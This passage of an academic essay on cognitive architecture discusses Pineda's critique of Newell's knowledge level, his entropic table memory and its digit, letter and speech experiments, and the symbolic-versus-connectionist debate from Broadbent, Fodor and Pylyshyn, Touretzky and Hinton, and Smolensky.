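Pineda's reasons for replacing the original knowledge level are also weaker than he suggests. Newell wrote that knowledge "can also be reduced to symbol systems", and he required such a reduction of every level, but Pineda reports him as holding that the knowledge level emerges from the symbol level and cannot be reduced to it. Pineda takes Newell and Simon's claims to imply that digital computers can understand and be conscious, and he rejects that conclusion. But Newell's definition of knowledge rests on predicting behaviour and doesn't involve consciousness. Someone could accept everything Searle said about the Chinese Room and still say that the room knows the answers in Newell's sense.

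A drawback of Pineda's reinterpretation is that it offers no law connecting people's interpretations to a machine's behaviour, whereas Newell's knowledge level had a law of behaviour, the principle of rationality. Pineda's knowledge level therefore looks more like a commentary on the machine than a level of it. Newell had denied that levels were merely a point of view, but the knowledge level becomes roughly that in Pineda's account.

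None of this refutes Pineda's argument about networks, which can be made without Newell's vocabulary. Without that vocabulary, the argument is that people describe a network as distributed, while the program that runs it stores each number separately. This requires only a program and a description of it, not a theory of knowledge.

### Modes of computing

If knowledge belongs to people, the level beneath it no longer has to consist of symbols. Pineda calls this level the mode of computing and defines it as the device or natural phenomenon that turns the representation of a function's input into the representation of its output. In a digital computer, this is the symbol level, where an algorithm rearranges symbols step by step. In an electrical analogue computer, the physics of a circuit produces the output almost at once, without such steps.

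Pineda gives an analogue machine three levels, fewer than a digital one needs: people's interpretation of its signals, the device, and the physical process that the device exploits. He extends the idea to sensors, each of which can be said to compute a particular function. A physical process becomes a computation only when someone interprets its inputs and outputs as the arguments and values of a function.

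A mode can contain several levels. For example, a Pascal program runs as assembly code, which runs as binary code, and Pineda places all three within the symbolic mode. His treatment of quantum computers is less convincing. He groups them with analogue devices and considers the term "quantum algorithm" informal, although quantum algorithms specify exact sequences of operations.

In the 2019 version, Pineda listed neural networks among the systems equivalent to the Turing machine and called them virtual machines within the symbolic mode. But in the journal version, he allows that specialised hardware, such as a neuromorphic processor, a chip whose circuits imitate neurons, could run networks without manipulating symbols. This limits his conclusion to networks that run on ordinary computers. One trained network, with the same weights and answers, could therefore belong to the symbolic mode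 on a laptop and to another mode on a neuromorphic chip.

### What connectionism would need

Fodor and Pylyshyn had accepted that networks could implement a language of thought, a mental system of symbols with its own grammar. Connectionists replied that networks provide a new class of algorithms, which reflect the brain's structure better and need no explicit symbols. Pineda sees an impasse between these positions.

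His argument reverses Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture, in which a network implements the symbols. In practice, engineers use a symbolic program to implement the network. Both arrangements could hold at once, with a language of thought running on a network that runs on a program. The symbols in the program would be numerals for connection strengths, while those in the language of thought would stand for things like ducks and otters. Pineda's argument therefore does not support the claim that thinking requires symbols for concepts.

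Pineda shares some of Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubts about what networks can do. As late as 2024, he wrote that networks could not express syntactic structure. This claim is hard to defend now that networks write grammatical prose and working programs, but his argument about levels does not depend on it.

Pineda argues that to escape the impasse, connectionism needs its own computing level, with a non-symbolic mode of computing that does not rely on the Turing machine. Without one, connectionists always run a local machine even though they describe a distributed one, and their networks offer no alternative to Turing's account of computing.

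A connectionist could answer that the brain already supplies this level and that the programs only model it, just as a digital computer can simulate a storm that is not itself digital. Pineda replies that this is circular, because a connectionist who is asked what kind of computing machine the brain is has to say that it is the kind neural networks describe. He adds that the Turing machine comes with a general theory of computable functions and a physical machine that computes them.

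The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who offers "a neural network" as a complete account of how the brain computes. Pineda wants such an account to specify the code in which the brain holds information, the operations on that code and the process of interpretation, and the label alone does not specify any of these. But it is not circular to describe neurons and their connections without mentioning artificial networks, and then test whether the two behave alike. Turing's model has a similar origin, since Pineda traces it to a person calculating with pencil and rubber on squared paper. Pineda does not repeat the charge in the 2019 or 2024 version.

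The comparison with storms works as a defense of connectionism as a theory of the brain, where the program is only a model. It works less well for claims about AI systems, because there the program is what people want to explain, so how it stores information matters directly.

Pineda is equally critical of the symbolic side. He argues that a Turing machine could not be the engine of the mind, because it does not interpret its own symbols. He also finds it plausible that brains use highly distributed formats, partly because people are poor at long calculations without external aids. Pineda says that nobody has yet identified the brain's mode of computing. Until someone does, he argues, the notion of computing explains nothing about the mind, and scientists could drop it as physicists dropped the ether. He expects the discovery of this mode to solve the problem of consciousness as well, which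 no existing theory of networks or symbols comes close to doing.

Pineda's own proposal is more modest, a table memory in which concepts share cells. He designed it to show that a machine can manipulate symbols and still have a distributed format. He classes it as symbolic, so it does not provide the non-symbolic level he asks connectionists for.

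## Pineda's alternative: a table memory in which concepts share cells

In 2018, Pineda presented the table memory as an extension of the Turing machine that is distributed at the symbol level, not only in people's descriptions of it. It can compute only functions that a Turing machine can compute, but it represents them differently.

### A function as a table

A program usually gives a rule for working out a function, but one can also list the function's value for every argument. Pineda draws this list as a table with a column for each argument and a row for each possible value. A mark in a column shows the function's value for that argument. The table represents a function if no column has more than one mark. An empty column means the function has no value for that argument.

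His main example has four arguments and seven possible values. He names each function after its values from left to right, so function 1247 gives the first argument the value 1, the second 2, the third 4 and the fourth 7. To evaluate a function, the machine goes to the argument's column, finds the mark and reads off the row. Pineda calls this table computing. The same short procedure works for every function and always ends, whereas each Turing machine needs its own transition table and may run forever.

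The drawback is the table's size. A table that adds two single digits needs 100 columns, one for each pair, and no finite table covers all whole numbers. Pineda accepts this limit and argues that brains and interactive systems often deal with small sets of inputs.

### Two functions in one table

To store a second function, the machine lays it over the first. A cell in the result has a mark if either function has a mark there, which is the logical operation OR. Storing 1247 and 2645 together gives this:

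| | Argument 1 | Argument 2 | Argument 3 | Argument 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Second function | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Values marked in the shared table | 1, 2 | 2, 6 | 4 | 5, 7 |

Both functions use the cell for value 4 in the third column, much as DUCK and CAT share a C in the crossword. By Pineda's definition, this makes the format distributed. The overlap also shows where the two functions agree, since the third column is the only one with a single mark. On a graph, their lines would cross there.

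The table now contains 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8 functions, one for each way of picking a marked value from every column. The machine stored only two of them. The other six are 1245, 1645, 1647, 2245, 2247 and 2647. Pineda regards these extra functions as a form of generalisation because they closely resemble the stored ones.

How useful they are depends on what the columns stand for. Suppose a table has columns for flying, swimming and fur, each with a row for yes and a row for no. Storing a duck and an otter marks both rows for flying and fur, but only the yes row for swimming. The table records which values have occurred in each column but not which occurred together, so it also contains two other animals. One swims but doesn't fly or have fur, which fits a trout. The other swims, flies and has fur, which would be an otter that can fly.

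Different sets of functions can therefore leave identical tables. Storing 1245 and 2647 would produce the same marks as storing 1247 and 2645, so the table can't be used to tell which pair was stored. Morales, Hernández and colleagues (2022), in *Entropic associative memory for manuscript symbols*, call the format declarative, partly because one can say exactly which cells represent a given object. One can do this for an object one already has in mind, but the table does not show whether that object was ever stored.

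Each cell in the table stands for one value of one argument, so the table, like the three-unit animal code, is distributed only in relation to whole items.

### Computational entropy

When a column has two marks, its argument no longer has a single value. Mathematically, the table holds a relation, which can link one argument to several values. In *Entropy, Computing and Rationality*, Pineda (2020) defines evaluating a relation as choosing at random among the marked values. He calls this relational-indeterminate computing.

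He measures how much a table leaves open by its computational entropy:

e = −(1/n) Σ log₂(1/vᵢ)

Here n is the number of columns and vᵢ is the number of marked cells in column i. An empty column counts as if it had one mark, because it offers no choice between marked cells. A column with one mark contributes 0 to the sum, a column with two marks contributes 1, and a column with four contributes 2. For the shared table, the entropy is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75. A table that holds only one function has an entropy of 0, and Pineda assigns the same value to every Turing machine.

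The formula also gives the number of functions in the table, which is 2 to the power of e × n. In the example this is 2³, or 8.

### Registering, recognising and retrieving

The memory uses one table as a store, called a register, and a second table of the same size to hold a cue. The first of its three operations, *registering*, adds an item to the store by OR. The second, *recognition*, checks that every mark in the cue also appears in the store, and rejects the cue if any mark is missing. With 1247 and 2645 stored, the cue 1345 fails because the second column has no mark at 3. The cue 1645 passes, even though it was never stored.

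*Retrieval* starts with the same test. If the cue passes, the machine builds a new function by choosing one marked value from each column at random, favoring values close to the cue. The cue 1247 might bring back 2247. Pineda, Fuentes and Morales (2021), in *An entropic associative memory*, consider this an advantage because people also reconstruct what they remember. They also stress that the memory can reject a cue at once. Many associative memories built from neural networks always return something, because they settle on the closest stored pattern.

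### Why removal loses information

The 2018 machine could also remove a function. For each column, it compared the function's marks with those in the store. If they were identical, it left the column alone, because another function might need the mark. Otherwise it deleted the function's mark. This rule correctly removes 1247 from the shared table. The 4 in the third column stays, the 1, 2 and 7 disappear, and 2645 is left.

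But if the machine had also stored 1645, the table would have looked the same, because it already contained that function. Removing 1645 would then delete the 1, the 6 and the 5, leaving only 2247, which nobody stored. Both functions that should have survived would be gone. The table would not show that anything was missing, whereas erasing a word from a crossword leaves a gap.

The damage occurs because OR doesn't record how many functions use a cell. Pineda and Morales (2022), in *Weighted entropic associative memory and phonetic learning*, replaced OR with addition, so that each stored function adds 1 to every cell it uses. If 1247, 2645 and 1645 were stored this way, the first column would hold a 2 in the row for value 1 and a 1 in the row for value 2. Subtracting 1645 would restore the earlier state exactly. A function can therefore be removed without damaging others that share its cells,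 although the counts still don't record which values occurred together.

Pineda and Morales introduced the counts for other reasons: treating each column as a probability distribution makes frequent values more likely in retrieval and lets the memory reject cues that match only rarely used cells. They also switched to Shannon's entropy, the standard measure in information theory, which is lower when some values are more common than others. For the three functions above, the entropy is about 0.69 instead of 0.75. The memory papers from 2020 onwards define no operation for removal.

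### The entropy trade-off

Pineda argues that this kind of memory works best at moderate entropy. When entropy is very low, the memory accepts little beyond exact copies of what it stored. When entropy is very high, it accepts almost anything and retrieves noise. At moderate entropy, it can recognise new examples of a familiar kind and still reject other things.

However, entropy alone can't identify this useful range. A table with 32 rows and one stored function has an entropy of 0 and accepts only that function. A table with a single row also has an entropy of 0, but it accepts every complete cue because every value falls in the same row. The two tables differ in the share of each column that is marked, so entropy has to be considered together with the number of rows.

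### The first test: handwritten digits

Pineda tested the 2018 memory on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. He first trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, to classify the digits. He then replaced its last part with ten registers, one for each digit. For every image, the rest of the network supplied 625 numbers, which he rounded to a fixed number of levels. Each register had a column for each of the 625 numbers and a row for each level.

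Pineda used OR to combine all the training images of each digit in one register, then presented 10,000 test images to the ten registers and applied the recognition test. A register's precision is the share of the images it accepts that belong to it, and its recall is the share of the images belonging to it that it accepts. In a second experiment, each register stored two digits, such as 0 and 5.

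| Digits per register | Levels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| One | 8 | 0.989 | 0.979 |
| Two | 4 | 0.963 | 0.992 |
| Two | 8 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Two | 16 | 0.989 | 0.979 |

With a single level, every register accepted everything, so recall was perfect and precision very low. Adding levels raised precision and eventually lowered recall. The two-digit registers had entropies of 0.822, 1.48 and 2.22 at 4, 8 and 16 levels, higher than the one-digit registers. Storing a second digit reduced accuracy only slightly, but the task was also coarser, since a register that holds 0 and 5 does not distinguish between them.

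These are good results for such a simple operation, since the registers kept the digits apart even though thousands of images shared the same cells. But much of the separation came from the network, which Pineda had trained on labelled digits to produce features that distinguish them. The layers he removed had recognised the digits about as well as the memory did. He replied that the relevant comparison was of cognitive architecture, because a memory stores images and a classifier only sorts them. The experiment supports the claim that overlapping storage can preserve distinctions already present in a network's features, but it doesn't show that the table could distinguish the digits from the pixels alone.

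### Retrieving images

The next version could produce images as well as accept or reject them. In *An Entropic Associative Memory*, Pineda, Fuentes and Morales (2020) reduced each digit to 64 features and added a second network that turned retrieved features back into an image. They used 57% of the images to train the networks, 33% to fill the registers and 10% to test the system. They tried registers with 1 to 512 rows and judged 32 and 64 rows satisfactory, with entropies of 3.1 and 3.8.

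Those two figures should be read with some caution. In August 2021, the *Author Correction* by Pineda, Fuentes and Morales (2021) reported that a programming bug had caused errors in the published graphs for the first two experiments. The corrected text describes recall as high instead of very high, and no longer calls its decline in the finest tables slight.

In the 2020 experiments, retrieved digits resembled their cues only when the registers held 1% or 2% of the available images, at an entropy of around 2. In the 2021 paper, most stayed recognisable until the entropy reached about 3. By then Pineda and colleagues had begun training the networks on either side of the table together, and they report that training them separately had given worse results. The quality of a retrieved image therefore depends heavily on those networks.

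The team also filled a 32-row register gradually, from 1% of the available images to all of them. Recall was very low at first and rose quickly, while precision fell only slightly. This fits the idea that overlap lets the memory generalise. When several registers accepted the same image, picking the one with the lowest entropy did no better than picking at random.

Rejection worked as intended in some cases where the networks alone went wrong. Some digits were so badly written that all the registers rejected them, including an 8 that looked like the Greek letter gamma. When the team bypassed the memory, the networks still drew a digit for these inputs, and in two cases it was clearly the wrong one. But the recognition test was too strict for incomplete images. With the top half of each digit covered, few cues passed until the team allowed up to three of the 64 features to fail. The memory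 then produced several possible readings, such as a 2, a 6 or perhaps a 4 for a half-hidden 2.

### Letters, speech and photographs

Morales and colleagues next used 47 classes of handwritten letters and digits. Putting capital and small letters with different shapes, such as A and a, into the same registers reduced the number of classes to 36 and hardly changed performance. With all the available images stored, registers of 64 columns and 64 rows reached a precision of 0.887 and a recall of 0.836.

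For comparison, they trained a dense associative memory, a neural-network design by Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield, on the same characters. It reached a precision of 0.781 on the test images. This result is of little use for comparing the two storage methods, because the table received features from a ten-layer network trained with labels, while the dense memory learned from the images. The classifier that the team had trained alongside its own network reached an accuracy of 0.9, and Morales and colleagues concluded that an associative memory is probably not the best tool for classification.

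Their figures also show how much the stored items recombine. After an average of 772 images, a register had an entropy of 4.5, or about 23 marked cells in each column of 64, so it contained roughly 10⁸⁷ functions. Morales and colleagues see this as room for imagination, but it also means that the register cannot distinguish the functions it stored from all the others. Even so, a cue with random values would pass all 64 columns only about once in 10²⁹ attempts, which helps explain why the memory does not accept everything despite so much overlap.

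Pineda and Morales applied the weighted version to the sounds of Mexican Spanish. They described each speech sound with 208 numbers, which a network reduced to 32 features, and gave each kind of sound its own register. They prepared the system with clean recordings that phoneticians had transcribed by hand. It then learned from noisy, unlabelled speech from radio and television, using the sounds it recognised to improve the networks and the memory. *Entropic associative memory for real world images* (2024) extends the model to more realistic pictures.

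The earlier experiments set aside a register for each class, as Pineda and Morales (2023) point out in *Imagery in the entropic associative memory*, so something outside the memory had to determine where each new item belonged. In the digit experiments, the labels determined the register. Pineda and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that this design presupposes an attention mechanism to choose the register.

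The digit and letter experiments were simulations on standard computers. Pineda and colleagues expect that parallel hardware, with all the cells working at once, could carry out each memory operation in two or three steps. In 2019 Pineda had already written that distribution is actual in this mode of computing but only simulated in neural networks. In these simulations, however, each cell of the table had its own memory address, so his objection to simulated networks may also apply to the table.

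## The view that networks implement symbol systems

Whereas Pineda puts symbols below a neural network, in the program that runs it, an older view puts them above the network. According to this view, people think by manipulating symbols, and a network of neurons or artificial units is just one kind of machinery that can do this. Psychologists could then ignore networks for most purposes, as programmers ignore transistors.

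### Broadbent's objection

In 1985 James McClelland and David Rumelhart proposed a distributed model of human memory as a rival to psychological theories such as John Morton's logogen model, in which each word has its own detector. The psychologist Donald Broadbent objected in *A question of levels* (1985). As Rumelhart and McClelland report in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), he accepted that memory is probably distributed, but he assigned this to Marr's implementational level, along with the physiology of the brain. He thought that psychology belonged at the computational level, and therefore that psychological experiments had no bearing on whether memory was distributed.

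Broadbent also argued that a system with localised storage can perform any computation that a distributed one can, and he did not think the evidence counted against local theories. Seeing a word makes it easier to recognise later, but the benefit depends on the form in which the word reappears, so theorists had proposed several logogens for each word. Broadbent suggested that the benefit might arise along the whole pathway that processes the word, which would make the extra logogens unnecessary.

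Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out Marr's algorithmic level, where most psychological theories belong. Experiments measure how long people take and which problems they find hard, and both depend on the method people use. Two sorting programs may give the same results, yet one may slow down far more as the lists grow. Local and distributed models of memory could therefore compute the same functions and still be different theories. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that experiments would struggle to distinguish some local models from distributed ones, but they argued that even if two theories predict the same data, neither has to be an implementation of the other.

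Other critics compared the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a high-level language, and the distributed model to the same program in assembly code. They asked why anyone should bother with the assembly code when the Pascal is simpler. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the two versions match exactly only because a compiler produces one from the other. Most possible assembly programs do not come from any Pascal program, and no compiler guarantees a match between psychology's higher and lower levels. They preferred a comparison with physics, where Newton's mechanics is a convenient approximation to quantum theory and fails in known circumstances. Similarly, "logogen" could be a rough name for a pattern that many units produce together, so a word might have the equivalent of half a logogen.

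This reply answers Broadbent's objection because it shows that a network can be a theory of how people think, though it doesn't show that any network is a good theory.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with connectionists that most connectionist models were theories of thinking. They counted any level at which a system's states represent the world as cognitive, and the units in these models, singly or in groups, do represent things. But they argued that the models fail as theories of thinking, and that networks could succeed only as implementations of a symbol system.

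Fodor and Pylyshyn place a syntactic level between the physical level and the semantic level, which they also call the knowledge level. Their syntactic level corresponds to Newell's symbol level. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, matches Pylyshyn's three levels with Marr's.

They call a system classical if it has two features. Its complex representations contain simpler ones as parts, or constituents, and its processes respond to how those parts fit together. For example, a classical machine might have a rule that whenever a string of the form P&Q appears on its tape, it writes P. Given A&B, it writes A, and the same rule works for C&D. A network could also infer A from A&B, if one unit stood for A&B, another stood for A, and a connection let the first activate the second. But the unit for A&B has no part that stands for A. Its label helps people read a diagram of the network,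 and changing the label would not affect how the network runs. To handle C&D, the network would need more units and another connection.

The traditional argument for constituents is that people can in principle understand endlessly many sentences, which a finite mind can do only by reusing parts. A Turing machine with more tape can handle longer expressions with the same transition table, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and so changes the machine. Connectionists doubted that people have this unlimited ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory and pointed out that people easily follow the long chains of clauses in "The House That Jack Built". But they preferred an argument that did not depend on unlimited ability.

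That argument is about systematicity. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say that John loves the girl without knowing how to say that the girl loves John, but native speakers are never in this position. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then thought is systematic too. The table lists the argument's premises and what would contradict each one.

| Premise | What would deny it |
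|---|---|
| Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, and animal thought is mostly similar | Minds with gaps, such as an animal that can learn to pick a square above a triangle but never a triangle above a square |
| A theory of the mind's basic design has to explain why such gaps don't occur | Evidence that learning or evolution removes the gaps from minds whose design allows them |
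| Shared constituents, and processes that respond to them, explain it | A symbol system that has the same gaps |
| A network has such constituents only if it implements a symbol system | A network with a different kind of internal structure that also affects what it does |

It follows that networks either give a false account of thinking or implement a symbol system that gives the true one.

The premise that thought is systematic is secure for people who speak a language. For animals, Fodor and Pylyshyn mostly bet that experiments would support them. They also anticipated that a connectionist might add a rule that every network able to represent one thought can also represent a systematically related one. They replied that this would restate that thought is systematic without explaining why, because the theory would still need a mechanism that produces only systematic minds.

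Constituents alone don't explain systematicity, because a symbol system can have them without being systematic. Its grammar might allow "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object. Such a system has constituents and obeys rules, yet it can represent the thought that John loves the girl but not the thought that the girl loves John. To exclude this case, Fodor and Pylyshyn have to assume that both expressions belong to the same grammatical category, which doesn't follow from having symbols. They can fairly reply that such a grammar would be contrived, whereas one should expect gaps like this in a network of unrelated units. That makes the symbolic explanation more natural, but not the only possible one.

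The argument depends most on its premise about networks, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that distributed representation does not help connectionists to deny it. A network might represent a cup by a pattern that includes a unit for having a handle. The feature is part of the pattern, but not in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary", because a set of features does not specify how its members fit together. If units stand for John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object, the set adequately represents "John loves Mary". But if Bill-as-subject, hates and Sally-as-object are added to represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", the same set also represents "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". One could add units for more specific roles, such as being the one who loves Mary, but the network would eventually need about as many units as there are sentences.

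They made a related objection to Paul Smolensky's favoured idea that a concept's representation changes with its context. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Saying that the meanings are merely similar doesn't help without an account of similarity that keeps the inference valid.

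These arguments count against networks that have only causal relations between units. Smolensky and the philosopher David Chalmers replied with networks that encode a sentence's structure in a pattern that does not literally contain the sentence's parts. Whether these networks merely implement symbols depends on whether the parts must be physically present and causally effective, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

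### Is it "mere" implementation?

Connectionists had also argued that networks, like brains, resist damage and do many things at once. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that these are properties of the machinery that implements a symbol system. The VAX, a common computer of the time, sent electrical pulses through a large share of its registers at once when it read from memory, but most of its programs worked one step at a time. A classical system could also resist damage if its registers spread their contents over a wide area. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that if networks only implement symbol systems, networks may constrain theories of the mind no more than biochemistry or quantum mechanics does.

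This conclusion goes too far. How a machine is built affects which operations are fast, and so which methods of thinking are practical. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a system's relative speed on different problems is evidence about its algorithm. A brain that can find a whole memory from a fragment in a few steps can use methods that would be too slow if it had to search its memories one by one.

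Hinton and colleagues had taken a more moderate view in 1986. They thought it fruitful to see distributed representations as one way of implementing schemes such as semantic networks, which store facts as links between concepts, and production systems, which work by if–then rules. They wrote that it would be wrong to see distributed representations as an alternative to such schemes. This view is surprisingly close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion, given that it comes from three leading connectionists.

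However, Hinton and colleagues wrote that distributed representations have powerful and unexpected emergent properties, such as the ability to find an item from part of its content and to generalise automatically. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it also becomes more likely to indicate that gorillas do, because it represents the two apes by similar patterns. Theorists who work with symbols could treat these abilities as basic operations, although ordinary computers have no easy way to perform them.

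Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this, since they allowed a symbol system to choose between rules by degrees. But Hinton and colleagues also suggested that a network might apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the extent that it was relevant. They suggested that symbolic schemes might capture only the coarse features of the network's behaviour. The mismatches Newell described between programs and circuits were faults, whereas Hinton and colleagues expected mismatches in networks that were working properly. If they were right, a set of rules could summarise a network's behaviour without being a program that the network runs.

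### A network that runs if–then rules

In *Symbols Among the Neurons* (1985), Touretzky and Hinton had already built a distributed network that runs a small production system. Its working memory holds triples of letters. If the memory contains (F A A) and (F B B), one rule replaces them with (G A B).

An alphabet of 25 letters gives 15,625 possible triples, of which about six are in memory at once. Touretzky and Hinton used 2,000 memory units instead of one for each triple. Each unit responds to six randomly chosen letters in each of the three positions, and therefore to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples. On average, about 28 units respond to each triple.

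The network stores a triple by switching on all the units that respond to it. The triple counts as present if nearly all of those units are on. Unrelated triples share less than one unit on average, so storing (F A A) leaves almost all the units for (C B R) off. The network deletes a triple by switching its units off. In Pineda's 2018 table, deletion could destroy other items, but here an unrelated triple would rarely lose more than one or two of its 28 units. Similar triples are more vulnerable. (F A A) and (F A B) share about six units, and if the memory holds many triples that begin with F A, it may be impossible to tell whether a particular one has been stored.

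To match a rule, the network uses two more groups of 2,000 units, each of which receives a copy of the memory. Units within a group inhibit one another so that only about 28 stay on, enough for one triple. Each rule has 40 units of its own, which support one another and the triples their rule needs, and inhibit the units of other rules. The whole network then settles, ideally with one rule active and its two triples selected. Finally, connections open between the rule units and the memory, and the winning rule switches memory units on or off.

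In a second version, a rule can contain a variable. For example, it can require triples of the form (x A B) and (x C D), where x is the same letter in both. (F A B) and (F C D) satisfy this rule, but (F A B) and (G C D) do not. Each letter has 40 units that represent it as the value of x, and the letters compete until one wins.

Both versions worked on small tests, with about six rules and two to six triples in memory. In one test, the network applied rules more than a thousand times overnight without its memory deteriorating. Touretzky and Hinton set the weights themselves, so the network did not have to learn the rules.

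They also found cases in which the matching process could fail. Suppose four rules each need (A A A), which is in memory, and another triple that is missing, while a fifth rule has both of its triples. The network may still choose a wrong rule, because the four partial matches together give (A A A) strong support. Hinton and colleagues later counted the influence of partly fitting rules as an advantage of distributed representation, but here it causes an error. A production system should apply only rules whose conditions hold, so in such cases the network implements one imperfectly.

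In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, if the triple (J L G) means that John loves the girl, the network can also store (G L J), meaning that the girl loves John, because its units cover every triple. But the units respond to J in the first position and J in the third independently, so the network can represent both thoughts only because its designers covered all the combinations. The variable can also appear only in the first position of a triple. A single rule therefore could not turn every statement that one person loves another into the statement that the second is loved by the first, because it would have to move both names. A triple also cannot contain another triple. The network implements a symbol system, but a much more limited one than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the mind required.

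Fodor and Pylyshyn cited one of Touretzky's networks, in which he had built standard programming tools such as stacks, as a clear case of implementation. In *Issues in Symbol Processing*, Touretzky (1987) argued that they went too far in denying that distributed networks could compose new structures from old ones, and he cited later networks of his own. But he also thought that connectionists might have to reimplement the symbol level instead of rejecting it, so the two sides disagreed less than the tone of the debate suggests.

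He also described a reason to doubt that trained networks are like this hand-built one. Engineers design a computer's circuits to carry out instructions, so a description in terms of instructions is bound to fit. A learning procedure only reduces a network's errors, and nothing requires the result to have a symbolic description. A hand-built network that works therefore shows that networks can implement symbols, but not that trained ones do.

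### Content over medium

Chandrasekaran, Goel and Allemang (1988) also gave networks a minor role, but for a different reason. In *Connectionism and Information Processing Abstractions: The Message Still Counts More Than the Medium*, they argued that a system's power on complex problems comes more from the content of its representations than from the medium that holds them.

In the domino puzzle from Newell's address, a program that represents the colours of the squares has the advantage, and so would a network that represents them. We cannot tell whether a system represents the colours from knowing that it uses symbols or that it uses weights.

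Fodor and Pylyshyn, by contrast, thought the form of representations was decisive. They held that a mind needs representations with constituents whatever it is thinking about, and that a network without them is the wrong kind of system however well chosen its features are. The argument from content is less favourable to symbols, because a symbolic program that represents the wrong things gains little from having constituents. Chandrasekaran and colleagues welcomed connectionism as a corrective to the view of the mind as a Turing machine. They also accepted that on problems close to the underlying machine's architecture, a network and a symbolic program can represent the task differently and so be rival theories. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that networks might account for processes that draw statistical inferences, but doubted that much of thinking was like that.

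The later success of machine learning does more to weaken the argument from content. Connectionists hoped that networks would learn the right content, so that nobody would have to specify it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues objected that someone would have to build a suitable starting architecture before the network could learn at all. This has proved a much smaller obstacle than they expected, since language models with one general design now learn grammar, arithmetic and programming from data. Their main point is easier to defend, because two networks with the same design can learn very different things. To explain why one of them can solve a problem, we still need to know what it has learned to represent.

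## The view that distributed representation needs its own level of explanation

Someone can know what a network represents without knowing what laws it obeys. In Newell's scheme, the symbol level has a full set of laws, so anyone who knows the program can predict what a working machine will do without examining its circuits. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky denied that most human thinking has such a level. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) proposed that exact laws hold among units smaller than concepts, and that symbolic rules describe the result only approximately.

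### The subsymbolic hypothesis

Smolensky began with the difference between a novice and an expert. A physics student who has just learned that voltage equals current times resistance applies the rule consciously, one step at a time. Symbolic programs model this well, because people can state such rules in words and check one another's use of them. An expert often sees the answer without applying any rule, and fluent speakers form sentences without thinking about grammar. Smolensky attributed these abilities to what he called the intuitive processor. Researchers in the symbolic tradition assumed that this processor also follows rules, but unconsciously, and that the rules use the same concepts as conscious thought.

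His alternative, the subsymbolic hypothesis, combines three claims:

- The state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit. Equations determine how the numbers change, and the connection strengths in those equations are its knowledge.
- A concept that people consciously use, such as coffee, has a distributed representation over these units.
- A complete, formal and precise description is generally practicable only at the level of the units, which Smolensky called subconceptual.

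The dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on the last claim. If some symbolic program described the patterns exactly, the network would merely implement that program, and Smolensky wrote that this would be a "genuine defeat" for his approach. An ordinary program can also simulate a network. The symbols in that program stand for activities and connection strengths rather than concepts, so Smolensky did not count the simulation as a symbolic model of thinking.

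Some units in Rumelhart and McClelland's model of English past tenses are subconceptual. They respond to combinations of sound features, such as a rounded sound between a front one and a back one, which nobody thinks about when saying "went". Young children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". Smolensky's explanation was that all the verbs share the same connections. Connections that produce "went" reliably among a few irregular verbs stop doing so when the child learns many verbs whose past tense ends in "-ed", until further practice corrects them. On this account, the child never had a separate entry for the past tense of "go" that could survive the change.

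Smolensky placed the subconceptual level between neurons and concepts because his networks resemble the cortex only in part. Like the cortex, they have quantities that vary continuously and connections that change with learning. But their units have no location in space and exchange only one kind of signal, whereas neurons use many.

Smolensky offered all this as a hypothesis and expected a proper test to take at least a decade. Even John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence who favoured logic, thought the proposed level plausible enough to explore. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), he thought it even more worthwhile to explore Smolensky's further conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient.

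### Newton's laws and Ohm's law

Rumelhart and McClelland had already compared symbolic theories to Newton's mechanics in their reply to Broadbent. Smolensky (1987), in *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain*, used the same comparison to reject the idea that levels of the mind resemble levels of a computer. Newton's laws match the level below them only approximately, whereas a compiled program matches it exactly. Quantum mechanics explains why Newton's laws describe a thrown ball almost perfectly but an electron in an atom badly. Smolensky wanted a theory of networks to explain, in the same way, when symbolic rules work and when they fail.

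He could state the conditions in one example, a network he built with Mary Riley that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if someone increases a resistance. One group of units represents whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same. Each unit in a second group represents a combination that the laws of physics allow, such as a rising resistance, a steady current and a rising voltage. Ohm's law is spread over all the units whose combinations conform to it, and no single unit represents the whole law.

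A *harmony function* scores every possible state of the network by how well that state fits the question and the connections. The units change their values hundreds of times, with a lot of randomness at first and gradually less, so the network tends to settle in a state of high harmony. Smolensky proved that if the question has exactly one answer and the network has unlimited time, it settles on that answer. It then behaves as if it contained Ohm's law, and it reaches its partial conclusions in roughly the same order as a program that applies rules.

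Under other conditions, the resemblance ends. Suppose someone specifies that the current and the resistance both rise while the voltage falls, which is impossible. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The network instead settles on a state that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible. If it has too little time, it makes more errors but still gives sensible answers.

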